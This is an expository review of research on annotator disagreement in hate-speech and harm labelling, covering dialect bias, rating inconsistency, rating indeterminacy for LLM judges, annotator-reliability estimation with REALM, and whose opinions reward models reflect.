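In the 2019 paper *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues examined widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech and offensive language. Tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive. Classifiers trained on these collections learned the association and were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect or its writer identified as African American.

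The association could have arisen only because the dialect tweets in these collections happened to be ruder, so Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on annotators. Crowd workers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. The tweets hadn't changed, so some of the labels must have depended on what the annotators were thinking about. The workers may have understood the tweets better, or they may have become more reluctant to criticise them.

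In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues compared annotators' toxicity ratings with their identities and beliefs. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Teaching annotators about the dialect might correct their ratings of African American English but would probably do little to change their ratings of anti-Black posts.

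### One standard or several verdicts

Several kinds of expertise can help an annotator judge harm. Someone who speaks the dialect knows whether a phrase is an insult or a greeting. A trained moderator knows what a platform's policy forbids. Someone who has often been a target of abuse may recognise a coded insult that others miss. These kinds of expertise can lead to different verdicts on the same post, because a policy may allow a post that its target recognises as an insult.

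One argument for a single standard is practical, since a platform must either remove a post or leave it up. A written policy helps the platform treat similar posts alike and lets a second moderator check a label against the rule. Some disagreement also comes from ignorance, as when an annotator misreads a dialect, and it would be odd to preserve that mistake as a point of view.

Annotators who know the same facts can disagree about how much harm is acceptable, and a single majority label leaves out the minority view. Suppose a comment demeans a group that makes up 10% of annotators, and only members of that group see it as toxic. If five randomly chosen annotators vote, the chance that at least three belong to the group is below 1%. A judge trained on the majority labels will learn to rate such comments as harmless.

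Two methods from 2022 keep each annotator's verdict separate. Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's label, which worked better than training on the majority vote. Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning" lets a developer choose the mix of annotators whose verdict the model predicts. Someone still has to decide which jury to use, or what share of people must object before a post is removed. But a developer who has kept the separate verdicts can change that decision later without paying for new labels.

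### Ratings that change with the wording

Keeping every verdict is less useful if many of them are passing reactions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, the preference dataset described earlier, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply. But PRISM's participants were comparing answers from several models, so the person may have scored the greeting differently depending on the other answers shown.

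The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm of requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words.

| Subject of the two requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
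| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individual ratings were about equally unstable for the app and the reactor. The increases and decreases for the app nearly cancelled out, but the average for the reactor fell by 15 points, so many annotators must have reacted to the wording in the same way. The first version referred to "ignoring alarms" and the second to suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms. A judge trained on these ratings could learn to treat the second wording as safer. However, only one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and annotators may have seen a difference that the researcher missed.

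### What removing inconsistent annotators does

To study the effect on harm labels, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. Three language models first sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each theme in which an annotator had rated at least five requests, the ratio is:

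$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of their ratings chosen at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates requests on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means their ratings vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset.

Annotators with ratios below the median rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of requests.

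The real effect may be smaller. In the simulations behind this result, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and compared their majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, or about 11%, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to about 19% of the requests, which may be where the reported figure comes from. Similarly, the 13.2-point gap is between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

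Removing annotators at random would also flip some verdicts. If 52 out of 100 people rate a request as harmful, a random 50 of those 100 will have a majority rating it as not harmful about a quarter of the time.

The flips also don't show that the remaining labels are better. The ratio compares ratings of different requests on the same theme, and some of those requests may deserve very different ratings. Suppose half of the weapons requests and half of the privacy requests are dangerous, and the rest are innocent. One annotator goes by topic and gives every weapons request a 90 and every privacy request a 50. Another reads each request closely and gives the dangerous ones a 90 and the innocent ones a 10. The second annotator's ratings are more accurate, but they vary more within each theme.

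The first annotator has a ratio of 0. The second has a ratio of about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Their filter would keep the first annotator and remove the second, raising the average rating from 60 to 70. The higher ratings in the real data could therefore come partly from removing people who distinguished between requests.

The ratio also depends more on the theme than on the annotator. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance that annotators' traits left unexplained, while lasting differences between annotators accounted for only about 11%. Removing annotators is a poor remedy if most of the inconsistency comes from other sources. Demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Beliefs may affect how toxic people find a post,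 as Sap and colleagues found, without affecting how consistently they rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. As a more direct check, they also recommend showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

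### When more than one rating is defensible

Even a careful annotator may have trouble choosing one label if the question allows several answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how this affects the evaluation of prompted judges. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguishes two causes. The text may give too little context to tell what its writer meant, or the task may depend on a vague concept, such as "stereotype".

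Suppose 100 people must label a comment as toxic or not toxic. Forty think it is clearly toxic, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 30 think either answer is reasonable. If those last 30 choose "not toxic", the dataset will record that 40% found the comment toxic. Now suppose a prompted judge is run many times and its assessments split the same way, but it outputs "toxic" in the runs where either answer seems reasonable. It will label the comment toxic 70% of the time. The judge and the people seem to disagree, but they differ only in which label they choose when either seems reasonable.

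Guerdan and colleagues propose asking annotators to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, 70% of annotators would accept "toxic" and 60% would accept "not toxic". A platform that removes comments when at least half of annotators accept "toxic" would remove this comment, but it would have kept the comment up if it had used single-choice labels.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by how well they matched people's single choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with the multiple-answer method. The researchers measured performance by how often a judge agreed with people on which outputs to block, and how accurately it estimated how common a property such as toxicity was.

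The size of the problem depends on how people settle unclear cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, describes this with β, which for toxicity is the probability that someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". In the example, β is 30 out of 60, or 0.5.

The datasets contained only single choices, so the researchers could not measure β for people and tried a range of values. They could measure it for the judges by asking each question both ways. When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, their β varied from 0.1 to 0.53. The best conventional measure, which compares the whole spread of ratings instead of the majority verdict, selected judges almost as well as the new method until β for people reached about 0.2 or 0.3. Collecting both kinds of answer for just 100 items was enough for most of the new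 method's benefit.

The method assumes that all annotators settle a given unclear case in the same way, which is doubtful for toxicity if their beliefs affect their ratings. The researchers' first recommendation avoids this problem with more precise instructions, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators exactly when to use it. The same advice probably applies to learned judges, because a judge trained on single choices will learn annotators' habits in unclear cases along with their opinions.

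### Learning whom to believe

If a developer thinks each item does have one right label, the remaining problem is to work out which annotators tend to give it. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability while training the model, using only the labels and a record of who gave them. Their method treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

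$$P(\text{annotator } i \text{ gives label } y) = \beta_i\, p(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the model's probability for label *y*, *K* is the number of possible labels, and β*ᵢ* is now the annotator's reliability, from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the whole expression. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together.

Suppose the labels are "toxic", "neutral" and "healthy", and an annotator marks a comment as healthy when the model gives that label a probability of only 5%. If the annotator's reliability is 0.8, the mixture gives the label a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2/3 = 0.107, and the loss is 2.24. If the reliability is 0.1, the loss is 1.19. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the model towards "healthy" or by lowering the annotator's reliability. If an annotator's labels repeatedly conflict with patterns in the rest of the data,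 the annotator's reliability falls and those labels have less influence on the model. In this example, the label's gradient on the model's prediction is about 23 times as large at a reliability of 0.8 as at 0.1.

The table shows the test accuracy of a model with 250 million parameters. Two of the datasets contain comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and GoEmotions contains Reddit comments labelled for emotion. The Dawid-Skene method also estimates annotators' error rates, but it assigns each item a single label before training begins.

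| Training labels | WikiAttack | WikiToxicity | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels as given | 84.6% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| Dawid-Skene | 91.6% | 69.9% | 60.6% |
| REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% | 61.5% |
| Gold labels | 96.3% | 74.4% | 70.2% |

On WikiAttack, half of the annotators agreed with the gold labels barely more often than chance. REALM still recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost by training on the raw labels. On WikiToxicity, majority voting did worse than using the raw labels, because unreliable annotators could outvote a reliable one. When each comment had only one label, which makes voting impossible, REALM raised accuracy on WikiAttack from 84.7% to 92.4%.

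These pools suit REALM unusually well. For each Wikipedia dataset, Ghiasvand and colleagues used the 150 workers who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least, out of more than 4,000, while an ordinary pool would have fewer people at the extremes. GoEmotions used trained annotators of similar quality, and REALM barely improved results there, leaving a gap of nearly nine points to the gold labels. Estimating each annotator's reliability therefore doesn't help much when all of them are about equally reliable.

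The gold labels for the Wikipedia comments are presumably also the majority votes of the original crowd workers, about ten per comment, so "reliable" would only mean agreeing with the majority.

### When the expert is outnumbered

REALM can make an error worse when most annotators share it. Suppose eight of ten annotators mistake a friendly phrase in African American English for an insult, and the other two know the dialect. The model will probably learn the majority's reading, and the two experts will then seem less reliable. REALM gives each annotator a single reliability for the whole task, so the experts' labels would also lose influence on other posts.

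Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test this case directly. In their simulations with "systematic" errors, each annotator usually makes a different kind of mistake, so the mistakes don't reinforce one another. Another simulation comes closer. It uses PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics with two possible answers each, so annotators who get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer.

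Two of the three simulated annotators were wrong 90% of the time. After ordinary training on these labels, the largest model scored 26%, so it had mostly learned the wrong answers. With REALM it scored 76%, close to the 78% it reached with correct labels. Most of the labels were wrong, so they can't explain this result on their own. The base model could probably answer many of the questions correctly already, so training gave more weight to the one annotator whose labels matched its answers.

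This help was not enough for a smaller model trained with REALM when nine annotators were usually wrong and one was usually right. The model scored 43.6%, worse than chance. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling annotators apart when there are only two labels. For disputed harm labels, the base model's help may also be undesirable, because it favours annotators whose labels match what the model already tends to predict.

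### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions of seven reward models with those of different groups of people. One source was a set of 493 questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. For answers on a scale, the measure of alignment is:

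$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{\text{average number of steps needed to turn one set of answers into the other}}{\text{number of answer options} - 1}$$

If a question has four options and a group's answers would have to move one step on average to match the model's, the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The overall level of alignment depended mainly on the reward model. Alignment with PRISM participants, which Elle calculated using a different measure of distance, ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But on the Pew questions, reward models tended to rank groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

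These rankings don't necessarily mean that the models reflect the opinions of particular groups. A reward model that gives similar scores to every answer will seem closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, which could produce similar group rankings for several models. Elle also compared the models with survey respondents instead of the annotators who labelled their training data, so the results can't show where the opinions came from.

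In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured how often nine reward models agreed with the choices that people from different demographic groups in PRISM had made between chatbot answers. The gap between the groups that a model agreed with most and least was 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion, 2.7 to 8.1 for location, and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. Most of the gaps for religion, ethnicity and location were statistically significant. However, small groups can produce large gaps by chance, and one model's 10.1-point gap for religion was not significant.

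Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps may arise because companies hire many of their annotators in a few regions. This is hard to check because developers rarely document who labelled their data. Two of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, share a base model but learned from different preference data. RM-Mistral-7B had gaps of 14.9 points for religion and 8.1 for location, while Eurus-RM-7B had gaps of 9.9 and 5.1. The choice of preference data therefore probably affects whom a reward model agrees with, but the two datasets differ in more than their annotators. A developer could isolate the annotators' effect by having different groups label the same answers and then training the same base model separately on each group's labels.
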